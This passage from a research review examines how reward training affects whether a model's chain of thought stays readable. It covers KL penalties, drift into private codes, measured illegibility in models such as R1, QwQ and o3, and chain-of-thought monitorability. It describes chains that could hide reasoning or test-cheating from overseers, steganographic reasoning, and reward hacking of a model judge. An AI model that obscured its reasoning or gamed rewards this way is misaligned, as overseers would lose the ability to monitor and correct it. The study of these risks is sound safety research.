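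The calculations so far assume a fixed reader, but correctness rewards usually train the whole response, including the answer, which changes the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) treats the response as one unit that scores 1 if valid and 0 otherwise. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalized optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to valid responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

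For the four chains, the filtered model gives the same probabilities as a single round: 0.562, 0.187, 0.002 and 0.249. Another round would change none of them, including the shorthand's. The filtered model always gives the right answer, even after the filler, so no chain has an advantage. Repetition is also harmless in the case that Phan and colleagues emphasize, where a program reads the answer off the end of the chain. Every successful chain then has an answer probability of exactly 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power.

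Repeated reweighting therefore causes drift only while the reader predicts the answer better from the shorthand than from plain text. Training the reader can remove that advantage, as in the filtered model, or increase it if the model gets better at predicting the answer from its own shorthand.

Dymetman doubts that real models reach the filtered model, because a network may be unable to represent it exactly. In a toy example with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate distribution is close to the filtered model and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output and is valid 98% of the time. With a KL weight below about 0.064, the second scores better on the objective, although it has lost most of the variety among valid outputs.

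Dymetman argues that this mechanism explains why models trained on correctness rewards answer correctly more often on a single attempt but become less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts. If chains collapse in this way, the ratio of sound to unsound chains also stops being fixed. The chain that remains may be sound, but the reward doesn't ensure it.

### Removing the penalty or moving its anchor

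Many developers now train without a KL penalty when a rule can check the answers. The usual objection to the penalty is that it slows learning and may not improve the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as a project that kept the penalty for stability. In work on answer-likelihood training, Zhou and colleagues used no penalty, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues used none in their main long-answer runs.

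Ackermann and colleagues used small Qwen 2.5 models to compare training with and without the penalty on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their rewards also included points for formatting.

| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
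| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With a rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and made little difference to the larger model's. With a language model as judge, training the larger model without the penalty failed badly. Ackermann and colleagues saw models add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high scores.

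An answer-likelihood reward uses a known reference answer, as the rule does, but a neural network computes the score from the chain, as with the judge. Strange text that raises the network's probability for the reference answer would therefore earn a reward. The judge results make that risk credible, but they don't measure it, because the judge rated correctness directly instead of predicting the answer.

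Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset its reference point from the starting model to the current one. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did this in long training on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using rewards that a program could check. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already wrote coherent chains. NVIDIA argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models without that preparation. It gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001 to keep training stable and outputs varied.

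As the model moved away from its starting point, the KL penalty came to dominate the objective and the updates shrank. NVIDIA therefore reset the reference model several times, especially when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and performance began to rise again. One later stage ended with a sudden increase in response length, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The KL penalty, with its moving reference, had not prevented this obvious departure from normal writing, so NVIDIA penalized responses that did not end properly.

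Each reset makes the model's current habits the new standard. Ackermann and colleagues derive the consequence. If every stage reaches its optimum, then after k stages the model's distribution is proportional to

p₀ · exp(r/β)^k = p₀ · exp( r / (β/k) )

This is the optimum of a single run with the weaker penalty β/k. In the four-chain example, one run at β = 0.1 leaves the shorthand at 0.6%. Six such runs, each starting from the result of the previous one and measuring the penalty from there, raise it to 43%. The chains become less readable even though the penalty in each run is ten times as heavy as in the table's final column.

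Resets and a correspondingly weaker penalty have the same final optimum, but training can produce different results with each. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on summaries of Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger one to judge the results. Both methods reached similar scores on the training reward, but resets scored much higher with the stronger judge. Gradually reducing the penalty closed part of the gap. Resets can therefore make a model less likely to exploit errors in its reward, even though they let it move further from the original text.

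Ackermann and colleagues prefer to replace the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which favors solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward, on the theory that rewards are more accurate there. It outperformed the KL penalty in all four of the GSM8K comparisons above, reaching 67.8% with the larger model and the language-model judge. But it doesn't limit how far the model moves from its starting point, so it protects readability only if unreadable text depends on rewards that are sensitive to small parameter changes. It would not discourage a shorthand that reliably helps the reader.

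Keeping chains close to the starting model can also conflict with the training objective. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added stronger KL penalties to their long-answer runs, the chains stayed longer, but the reference answers became less probable.

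## When the model learns to read its own chains

In the four-chain example, the private shorthand spread because a fixed reader predicted the answer slightly better from it. Most answer-likelihood training also changes the reader, through the answer term. RLPR, the mean-token method, has no such term, but it updates parameters that the model also uses for reading. A word can therefore take on a new meaning for both writer and reader, even if it was never a better clue than the word it replaced.

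### Relabelling the chains leaves the answer likelihood unchanged

Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of chains, so that each chain z gets a new text σ(z) and no two chains share one. Change the writer so that it produces σ(z) as often as it used to produce z, and change the reader so that it responds to σ(z) as it used to respond to z:

p′(σ(z)|x) = p(z|x) and p′(y|x,σ(z)) = p(y|x,z)

Summing over all chains then gives

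Σ_z p′(σ(z)|x) p′(y|x,σ(z)) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z) = p(y|x)

The average log-probability reward also stays the same, as does the average of any other reward that depends on the chain only through p(y|x,z). Only terms that depend on the text itself, such as a KL or length penalty, distinguish the two versions.

Suppose the question is whether 3/7 or 4/9 is larger, and the chain is a single word, "first" or "second". The right answer is 4/9. With invented probabilities:

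| | Writes "first" | Writes "second" | 4/9 after "first" | 4/9 after "second" | 4/9 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meanings | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| Writer and reader both swap | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Only the writer swaps | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.275 |
| Both halfway through a swap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |

After a complete swap, the model answers exactly as well as before, but a person reading its chains would usually conclude that 3/7 is larger.

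The last row suggests why training might not get there. Training changes the model in small steps, and a model that shifted both meanings gradually would first get much worse at the task. A word that isn't in use can gain a meaning without this large drop. Suppose the writer occasionally writes "marble" where it would have written "second", and the reader at first gives 4/9 a probability of 0.5 after it. While the word is rare, this barely hurts performance, and the answer term raises that probability each time the word appears. Once it reaches 0.95, "marble" gets the same reward as "second". This argument doesn't show that "marble" is likely to spread, only that the answer likelihood doesn't prevent it.

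### Networks that drifted away from English

Researchers ran into the problem years before reasoning models, when they trained pairs of small networks to complete a task by exchanging messages in English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) taught networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The networks first imitated 5,808 human negotiations, then learned by reinforcement, with the points they won as the reward. When both partners learned, their messages diverged from human language, so the researchers froze one partner and trained the other once on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The learning partner's average score against the imitation model rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, while its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers did not publish measurements of the runs in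 which both partners learned.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift in two translation networks trained together. One, the writer, translated French photo captions into English, and the other, the reader, translated the English into German without seeing the French. Both first trained on translated talks. In joint training, the writer's reward was the log-probability that the reader gave to the reference German caption, and the reader learned to make that caption more probable. If the English message is treated as the chain, the writer's reward is the chain term of the log-probability objective, and the reader's training is the answer term.

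The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure word overlap with a human translation. A falling English score means the English is drifting away from the human translation.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Writer and reader | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
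| Both, with a language-model penalty | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with penalty and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training raised the German score by about eight points and cut the English score by more than half. Training the reader alone, which leaves the English unchanged, gave about three quarters of that improvement. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the jointly trained writer produced "a old teaching black watching on the table", with the last word repeated several times. The reader still wrote about an older man. The "marble" case occurred in a trained network when one pair used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contains "child", although "punk" was never paired with "child" in any training data.

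The language-model penalty in the table lowers the reward for messages to which a separate model of English assigns low probability. It recovered most of the lost English score, but it acts on fluency, not meaning. Grounding adds a reward from a fixed network that scores how well the message matches the photograph. Writers trained with the penalty alone produced slightly more probable English than those that also had grounding, but strayed further from the correct translation. When Lee and colleagues used both, they saw no reassigned words like "punk". Both remedies also improved the German, so the drift wasn't necessary for doing the task well. A KL penalty against the starting writer should prevent somewhat more drift than the language-model penalty, because the starting writer is given the question and would assign "punk" a low probability in a caption about a child.

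Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested the messages on people. A speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the scene. The reward is a form of correctness reward, 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Speakers that learned from scratch reached 98% with the listener they had trained with, but only 50%, or chance, with people. Another speaker began as an image captioner, and people scored 78% with its descriptions. After training on the reward, it reached 82% with its own listener but 62% with people. Adding a KL penalty raised the human score to 69%.

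In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker ranked the captions, people did slightly better than the trained listener, 92% against 88%. When training also changed how both networks processed the images, the listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%. For one pair of scenes, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both, so people had to guess, but the listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues infer that training had given the caption an additional meaning for the two networks, perhaps the color of the hat or the brightness of the picture. No measure of how natural the text is could detect this, because people wrote every caption.

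Another remedy is periodic relearning. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues copy the current writer and train the copy with a reader on the task for a limited time. The copy then translates a set of sentences, and the original writer trains briefly to imitate those translations before the cycle repeats. Brief imitation is meant to pick up regular patterns and miss irregular ones. In the French–English–German relay, ordinary joint training improved the German by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English by 10.2. Relearning improved the German by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level.

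The protection ends when relearning stops. Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, and each time the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. Relearning also made the English more fluent without making it match the photographs any better. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), found that relearning leaves the model assigning lower probability to human text, whereas training that mixes in human examples can collapse late in a run. The paper combines the two methods.

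### One network in both roles

A model that answers from its own chain resembles these pairs, because text passes from a writer to a reader and both adapt to the reward. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest match. One transformer writes the chain and then predicts the answer from the chain alone, without the question. The reward is the log-probability of the reference answer minus the log-probability that the untrained model gives the same answer after writing its own chain. Training includes the answer term at full weight. Viteri and colleagues concede that a writer and reader of unlimited capacity could hide the whole question in the chain through an "unnatural bijection", a relabelling of the kind above.

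The differences between the two settings make it hard to apply the drift figures to answer-likelihood training. Lee and colleagues used recurrent networks with 256 hidden units and pretrained them on a modest set of talks. A large language model has been trained on each common word in an enormous number of contexts, so the word's meaning is presumably harder to overwrite. The writer and reader also share parameters, so a change in what the model writes can alter how it reads without a second network having to adapt, which might help a code form. But the model uses the same parameters to understand questions, which stay in ordinary language, and changing a word's meaning everywhere would damage that understanding. In most answer-likelihood methods the reader also sees the question, so the chain needs to carry less information than an English message in the relay.

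### What each safeguard charges for a private code

Swapping "first" and "second" gives a way to compare safeguards. The penalties below are in different units, so only the size of each one relative to its safeguard's own scale matters.

| Safeguard | Charge for the complete swap |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on chains, with a weight of 0.001 | 0.0018 off the objective |
| Frozen reader, or a fixed separate model as scorer | Probability of 4/9 falls from 0.875 to 0.275 |
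| Limit on change in the overall answer distribution | None |
| Limit on change in the answer distribution given each chain | Divergence of 4.35, against a budget of 1 or less |

Freezing the reader discourages the swap because the reader can no longer change along with the writer. When the two share parameters, the developer has to compute the reward from a saved copy of the starting model, because dropping the answer term alone does not freeze the reader. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a fixed listener that had been trained on informative human captions. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% with the fine-tuned captioner and from 81% to 86% with one of the speakers that rank ready-made captions. It barely changed with another ranking speaker, and fell from 71% to 68% with a speaker trained on captioning alongside the game.

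A frozen reader also keeps its mistakes, which the writer can exploit. In the negotiation experiments, goal-trained models tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people. The reinforcement-trained model reached a deal with people 67% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitation model.

Using a separate model as scorer helps only if that model doesn't learn from the writer's chains. The readers in the translation relay and the picture game were separate networks, but they drifted along with their writers. A fixed scorer from another model family would also not share the writer's quirks. But the scorer's success shows that the chain leads the scorer to the answer, and the trained model may read the same words differently when it produces its own answer.

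Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitorability Is Trainable* why it matters which answer distribution a developer constrains. Keeping p(y|x) close to that of the starting model does not stop the reader from changing, though it seems a natural way to preserve behavior. In the example, p(y|x) is 0.875 before and after the swap, so the constraint does not penalize the swap. Estimating p(y|x) is also hard because it requires averaging over chains.

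In their example, a model writes code and cheats on the tests half the time, and its chain always describes what the code then does. If the chains are reversed, so that honest code always follows a chain about cheating and cheating code always follows an honest-looking one, the chain still predicts the code perfectly and the model still cheats half the time. The reversed version would therefore earn the same reward for informative chains and stay within the same limit on the overall rate of cheating.

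Anwar and colleagues instead constrain p(y|x,z), the distribution of answers after each chain. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, which for one chain is the sum over answers of (new − old)²/old. In the swap, the probability of 4/9 after "first" rises from 0.20 to 0.95, a divergence of 3.5. After "second" it falls from 0.95 to 0.20, a divergence of 11.8. The average, weighted by how often the new writer uses each word, is 4.35. Their main experiments used divergence budgets between 0.4 and 1, and training put more weight on the constraint whenever the measured divergence exceeded the budget.

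The constraint acts only on the answer tokens, so it limits how much the reader changes. The writer can still produce different chains, which can change p(y|x). For example, the cheating model could become honest by writing chains that already led to honest code. In one coding experiment, the starting model wrote correct code from the retrained model's chains 47.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the retrained model, which suggests that the reader had hardly changed.

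An unused word can still get past the constraint when there are few possible answers. If the starting reader gives 4/9 a probability of 0.5 after "marble", raising that to 0.95 produces a divergence of only 0.81, even if every chain uses the word. For an open-ended answer that starts at a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.95 produces a divergence of about 900. The constraint therefore protects meanings much better when the answer is long or hard to guess. Like a frozen reader, it also holds chains to the starting model's understanding of them, which may include shorthand people cannot follow.

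### Evidence that training seldom finds a private code

Viteri and colleagues accept that a code is possible but argue that the KL penalty and the biases of gradient descent make natural-language reasoning easier to find. Their main evidence is that the trained chains also help other models, including GPT-2, predict the answers, and GPT-2 is too weak to decode an elaborate cipher. This is strong evidence against a wholesale code but weaker evidence against partial drift, since a chain that ends by stating its result would help almost any reader even if some of its earlier words had changed meaning.

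*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) adds that models learn to reason inside innocuous-looking text much less readily than in an openly illegible code. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a fluent chain that hides a second calculation. The finding is less reassuring about chains that become visibly strange.

The drift experiments also limit this reply. Lu and colleagues concluded from their stopped runs that drift is robust and not caused by an unstable starting point. In these small networks, gradient training readily produced piecemeal changes, such as dropped grammar, repeated words and a new use for "punk". It even gave "Mike has a hat" a private meaning, with no reward for concealment. But the listener only had to use that caption to choose between two pictures, and a chain that carries out a calculation in a private code would need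 far more coordination between writer and reader.

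## Measured loss of readability in trained models

Most measurements of readability in large models come from training on correctness rewards. They apply directly to the probability reward, which has the same expected gradient as a correctness reward, and less directly to the log-probability reward.

### Fourteen models on graduate science questions

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained to imitate R1's chains.

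Jose cut each chain into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o score every chunk. A score of 1 means clear prose, and higher scores mean less legible text. In R1's answers to a chemistry question, text that scored 3 was merely condensed. Text that scored 5 had stray words, as in "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". Text that scored 7 or 8 contained a few chemical terms among unrelated words. Jose considers text above 5 hard to monitor.

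Every reasoning model tested except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible chains, then returned to clean text for its final answer. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek trained both R1 models, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose attributed the problem to reinforcement learning. Chains usually began clearly and got worse as they went on. They were also less legible on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for their greater length. The abstract of his paper links larger models to less legible chains within the same training approach, but his post describes legibility as mostly uncorrelated with size.

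The R1 result did not hold up when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026). Jose had used a service that passes requests on to companies hosting open models. Both runs used the same grader and the same 100 questions, with three responses to each.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
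| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from the second host scored above 5. On the questions where the original chains had averaged 7 or more, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the second host's 48%. Both hosts were supposedly running the same model, so R1's training cannot explain the difference. The original host had most likely set the model up badly. Jose accepted this and replied that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is therefore much weaker evidence, and R1-Zero's score may have the same flaw.

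### What QwQ gains from its illegible text

Jose ran his two most informative tests on QwQ. He thinks the choice of host affected these results less, but he isn't confident.

In the first test, he cut each chain at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately. The paper's abstract gives a 53% fall in accuracy, while the post gives a 36% increase in incorrect answers. The two figures are compatible. If QwQ originally got 40% of answers right, a 53% fall would leave 19% right and raise wrong answers from 60% to 81%, an increase of about 35%.

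The test removes everything after the cut, including any clear reasoning. A commenter on Jose's post raised this objection and proposed deleting only the nonsensical words. Jose doubted that a language model could tell which words mattered. He repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results, but that version still removes the rest of the chain.

Removing a passage of reasoning can lower a model's accuracy even if the passage is useless, because the model then has to answer in a format it never saw in training. In the same discussion, Caleb Biddulph described a model trained to make biased loan decisions. At his request, another researcher made the model answer without its usual reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. Biddulph thinks the change mostly confused the model and that the missing text had carried no information.

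Biddulph suggested a better test, which was to delete the illegible text, train the model briefly on the shortened chains, and measure its accuracy. The critic gave a 90% chance that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% for the models Jose studied. Jose expected a larger loss for chains as strange as those of OpenAI's o3, but had not run the experiment.

In the second test, Jose drew 100 responses from QwQ to each question. To hold question difficulty fixed, he correlated the legibility of the chains with whether the answers were right separately for each question. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061.

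The tests suggest that QwQ gets some benefit from continuing after its text degrades, but that degraded chains do about as well as readable ones. Jose infers that the model has not found a more powerful way to reason than ordinary language, which seems right. But the results don't show whether the strange words help the model reason, because both findings could come from either sound reasoning mixed with meaningless filler or a private code exactly as good as English.

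A correlation as small as 0.061 can also matter. If half the chains were illegible and half the answers were right, it would correspond to an accuracy gap of about six percentage points, which repeated reweighting can amplify. In the discussion of Jose's post, another researcher reported feeding complete QwQ chains back to the model and finding that the more illegible ones led to more correct answers. The effect disappeared after controlling for length, so the chains' length may explain it.

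### Judges and weaker readers

All of these scores depend on a language model's judgments. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes how difficult it is to reproduce illegible chains in open models and the limits of using language models as judges. Scores can differ between judges, and may rise because a chain contains Chinese words that make sense in context. Jose had also heard that his grader gave poor scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

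Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a practical test instead of a judge. They collected about 84,000 chains from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. Two small models then tried to answer each question after reading progressively longer portions of the chain. A chain scores well if the small models' average accuracy across the portions is high.

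The rankings reported by Roytburg and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the most accurate models write the chains that weaker models find least useful. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% and came tenth of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi K2 and a later version of R1, each at 70%, came first and third. Across the 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a correlation of −0.35, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in four. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of the reward. R1's third place supports the re-run, since weak models could hardly have made such good use of gibberish.

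### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on example chains, and reported that the model mixed languages and repeated itself. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on readable chains, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. It also added a language-consistency reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

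The drop in performance suggests that mixing languages helped slightly, but the model need not have developed a new language to get that benefit. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a post about a later DeepSeek model, points out that bilingual people mix languages in their own notes. Even if the model had copied such notes word for word, the language-consistency reward would have discouraged the mixing, and performance might still have dropped.

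The later model, DeepSeek V3.2, was trained with a similar reward and a penalty for length. On puzzles about the order of events, its chains grew terser as they went on, dropping verbs and the spaces after commas. It still occasionally used a Chinese word that made sense in context, such as the one for "at least".

*The Unintelligibility is Ours* argues that this is human shorthand. The model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word takes one token and each abbreviation takes two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out, so the shorthand didn't reduce the length penalty. In some of the Chinese, the model also wrote a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. People typing Chinese phonetically can easily make this mistake, but it would be odd in an invented language. These are selected examples from one model, but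 they are good evidence against the idea that every terse chain is an efficient code.

### OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The strangest published chains come from OpenAI's o3. Jose quotes one containing "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible". In the chains that OpenAI and Apollo Research studied, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, according to the discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*. Some of the odd words have a recognizable meaning, such as "watchers" for people who might be checking o3's work.

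Bronson Schoen, who worked on that study, says in the discussion that o3's long runs of repeated words seem to come largely from safety training, which fine-tuned the chains directly. Chains from before that stage contain far less repetition, although they already used words in new ways. He compares these earlier chains to personal notes that nobody else could read. The correctness reward may therefore plausibly have caused o3's shifting vocabulary, but it does not explain the most extreme gibberish well.

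OpenAI's newer models have not become uniformly clearer. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in the same discussion, that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that these words often made sense where they appeared and were more frequent when the model was stuck in repetitive loops.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with GPT-5.6. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the chains are shorter and more compressed, which gives monitors less to examine. This decline does not necessarily mean that the text is harder to read. Monitorability is how much an overseer can detect from a chain, and a short chain in perfect English can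 still omit what the overseer needs.

### Attempts to make chains illegible

Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused their style. In a set of small controlled experiments, researchers varied the training. They started from two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them on mathematics with a correctness reward.

Raising the sampling temperature was the most effective way to produce strange text. Temperatures above 1 make a model pick improbable tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small extra reward for unpredictable text, accuracy on grade-school problems rose or held steady while odd words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" accumulated in the chains. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, little or no strange text appeared in these runs. In longer training on harder problems, a model trained at 1.5 still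 produced some odd words when the researchers sampled from it at the ordinary temperature of 1.

The calculations remained readable between the odd words, and the model did not appear to use the nonsense. Training can therefore add illegible text to a chain without moving the reasoning into it. However, these runs were short, and with longer training a model that already produces stray words might start using some of them in its reasoning.

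Length pressure had a different effect. The researchers deducted 0.002 from the reward for each token by which a response missed its target length. With a target of 10 tokens for some problems and 500 for others, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% on the 500-token problems. The extra 260 tokens reduced its reward by 0.52, about half the value of a right answer, yet the model had not developed a compact code to avoid the penalty. After longer training with a 50-token target, the model learned to write exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the researchers lowered the target gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining text wasn't always coherent, but people could generally read it.

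Pressure to write longer chains may harm readability more than pressure to write shorter ones. In an informal run on forecasting questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to shorten its chains because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. A penalty that kept the chains near 1,000 tokens led to rambling, half-coherent prose, and a higher target led to complete gibberish. The experimenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it is plausible because padding is an easy way to meet a minimum length.

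In the controlled experiments, researchers also reversed the KL penalty, rewarding the model for moving away from its starting distribution. At ordinary or high temperatures, the model often solved the problem in plain English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks or random tokens. At a temperature of 0.3, its output often stayed fully legible.

*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an even more direct attempt, in which the model was rewarded partly for text that a classifier flagged as illegible. In one run the model put a block of illegible text before a readable chain, and in another it repeated its last sentence many times. Rewarding illegibility thus led the model to easy ways of triggering the classifier. According to the post, a weak model and a small training run could miss what happens at larger scale, and the same caution applies to all the experiments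 here.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Researchers and commentators have proposed several causes for strange chains. More than one could operate in the same model.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Strange chains succeed more often than plain ones of the same length, or need fewer tokens. |
| By-products of training | Deleting the strange words costs almost nothing once the model has adjusted to their absence. |
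| Clearing a rut | Strange passages follow repeated failed attempts, new ideas come after them, and other filler works equally well. |
| Deliberate concealment | Strange wording clusters around matters that an overseer would object to. |
| Natural drift | Vocabulary moves further with more training, goes in different directions in different runs, and brings no gain in accuracy. |
| Conflicting habits | Strangeness appears on problems that call up two learned routines at once. |
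| Imitation of human notes | Strange chains contain human abbreviations and human mistakes. |

The efficient-language explanation has the least support so far. QwQ's illegible chains had no clear advantage, V3.2's shorthand saved no tokens in the passage examined, and length pressure produced no working code. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* adds that people who solve hard problems invent notation but seldom a whole language. A commenter replied that inventing a language is hard work for a person, whereas every training update changes a model's representation of words anyway. This makes gradual changes in meaning plausible but doesn't show that they improve the reasoning.

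By-products can arise because a correctness reward reinforces every token in a successful response. If a model happens to produce a stray word after a good idea, training makes both more likely. For words unrelated to success, these effects cancel out on average, but the controlled experiments used only five responses per question, so chance could easily have reinforced some of them. The ignored words in the high-temperature runs fit this explanation well.

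Jose prefers a related account, in which strange tokens carry no reasoning but still trigger useful computation inside the network. He calls these tokens vestigial, but Biddulph, who introduced the term, uses it for text that does nothing for the trained model, except that removing it may confuse the model. The retraining test would help distinguish the two cases, because a model could adapt more easily to losing useless text than to losing tokens that trigger useful computation.

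One o3 chain is consistent with the idea that repetition helps a model get out of a rut. The model repeated "disclaim" and "vantage" many times, wrote that it was going insane, and then resumed the task. A single episode can't show that the repetition helped. Schoen observed that such loops mostly appeared after safety training, which makes it less likely that the model learned them because they led to right answers.

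Concealment explains o3's odd vocabulary poorly, since the odd words were more common on science questions than in tests for scheming. Natural drift explains shifts in meaning, like that of "watchers", better than it explains the high-temperature runs, where the same odd words appeared across several random seeds. Something in the starting model must have made those words likely. There is no comparable evidence for or against conflicting habits as an explanation.

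### Whether readability is the default

Claude models wrote readable chains in Jose's tests and were among the strongest models of their time, so a high-performing model can write readable chains. People disagree about whether this also shows that training on answers leaves chains readable by default.

In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, Schoen argues that the readability of Claude's chains doesn't show that chains stay readable by default. According to that discussion, Anthropic trained directly on chains until Claude 4.5 and fine-tuned later models on chains from the earlier ones. It had also accidentally shown some chains to the graders that set the reward. Any of these could have kept the chains close to the friendly prose that Anthropic rewards in answers. Schoen claims only that, without countermeasures, words gradually acquire meanings that outsiders don't share.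 He does not claim that models will invent an alien language, and he expects easy remedies to exist.

In the same discussion, Nostalgebraist considers o3 the exception. Models from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other companies write chains much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3. If training on answers normally produced strange chains, at least one of the other companies should have ended up with them too, using a simple recipe. On this view, a model that starts reinforcement learning with readable habits may keep them, and the reward has little effect on the style.

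Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what pressure those companies applied to their chains. That is true, but nostalgebraist points out that if strange chains count as evidence that chains become strange by default, and readable chains only suggest hidden countermeasures, then no model's behavior could count against the claim. The effect of a countermeasure is also unpredictable, since OpenAI's fine-tuning of o3's chains apparently made them more repetitive.

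The most useful cases are R1-Zero and o3 before its safety training, because their chains were under the least pressure, as far as is known. Both models' chains departed from ordinary prose. R1-Zero mixed languages, but nostalgebraist found it far easier to read than o3. Some drift therefore seems normal when nothing opposes it, but how much depends on the starting model and on training details that companies seldom publish. Claude's readability is weak evidence about what happens by default, because both sides can explain it.

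### What is known under answer-likelihood rewards

None of the models above is known to have been trained on an answer-likelihood objective, and no study appears to compare legibility across reward types at equal accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare rewards on accuracy, perplexity and chain length, but a chain can be illegible at any value of these. The closest result to a legibility measurement is Viteri and colleagues' finding that other models, including GPT-2, could use chains from a model trained on a log-probability reward. Their test resembles Roytburg and colleagues' test with weaker readers, but it has no matching result for a correctness reward.

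R1-Zero is the best available guide to how the probability reward might affect readability. Zhou and colleagues also started from base models and used no KL penalty, so some language mixing would be unsurprising if they trained for long enough. But their reward doesn't depend on luck in sampling the answer, so it might reinforce fewer incidental features of the chains, although the chains themselves still vary by chance.

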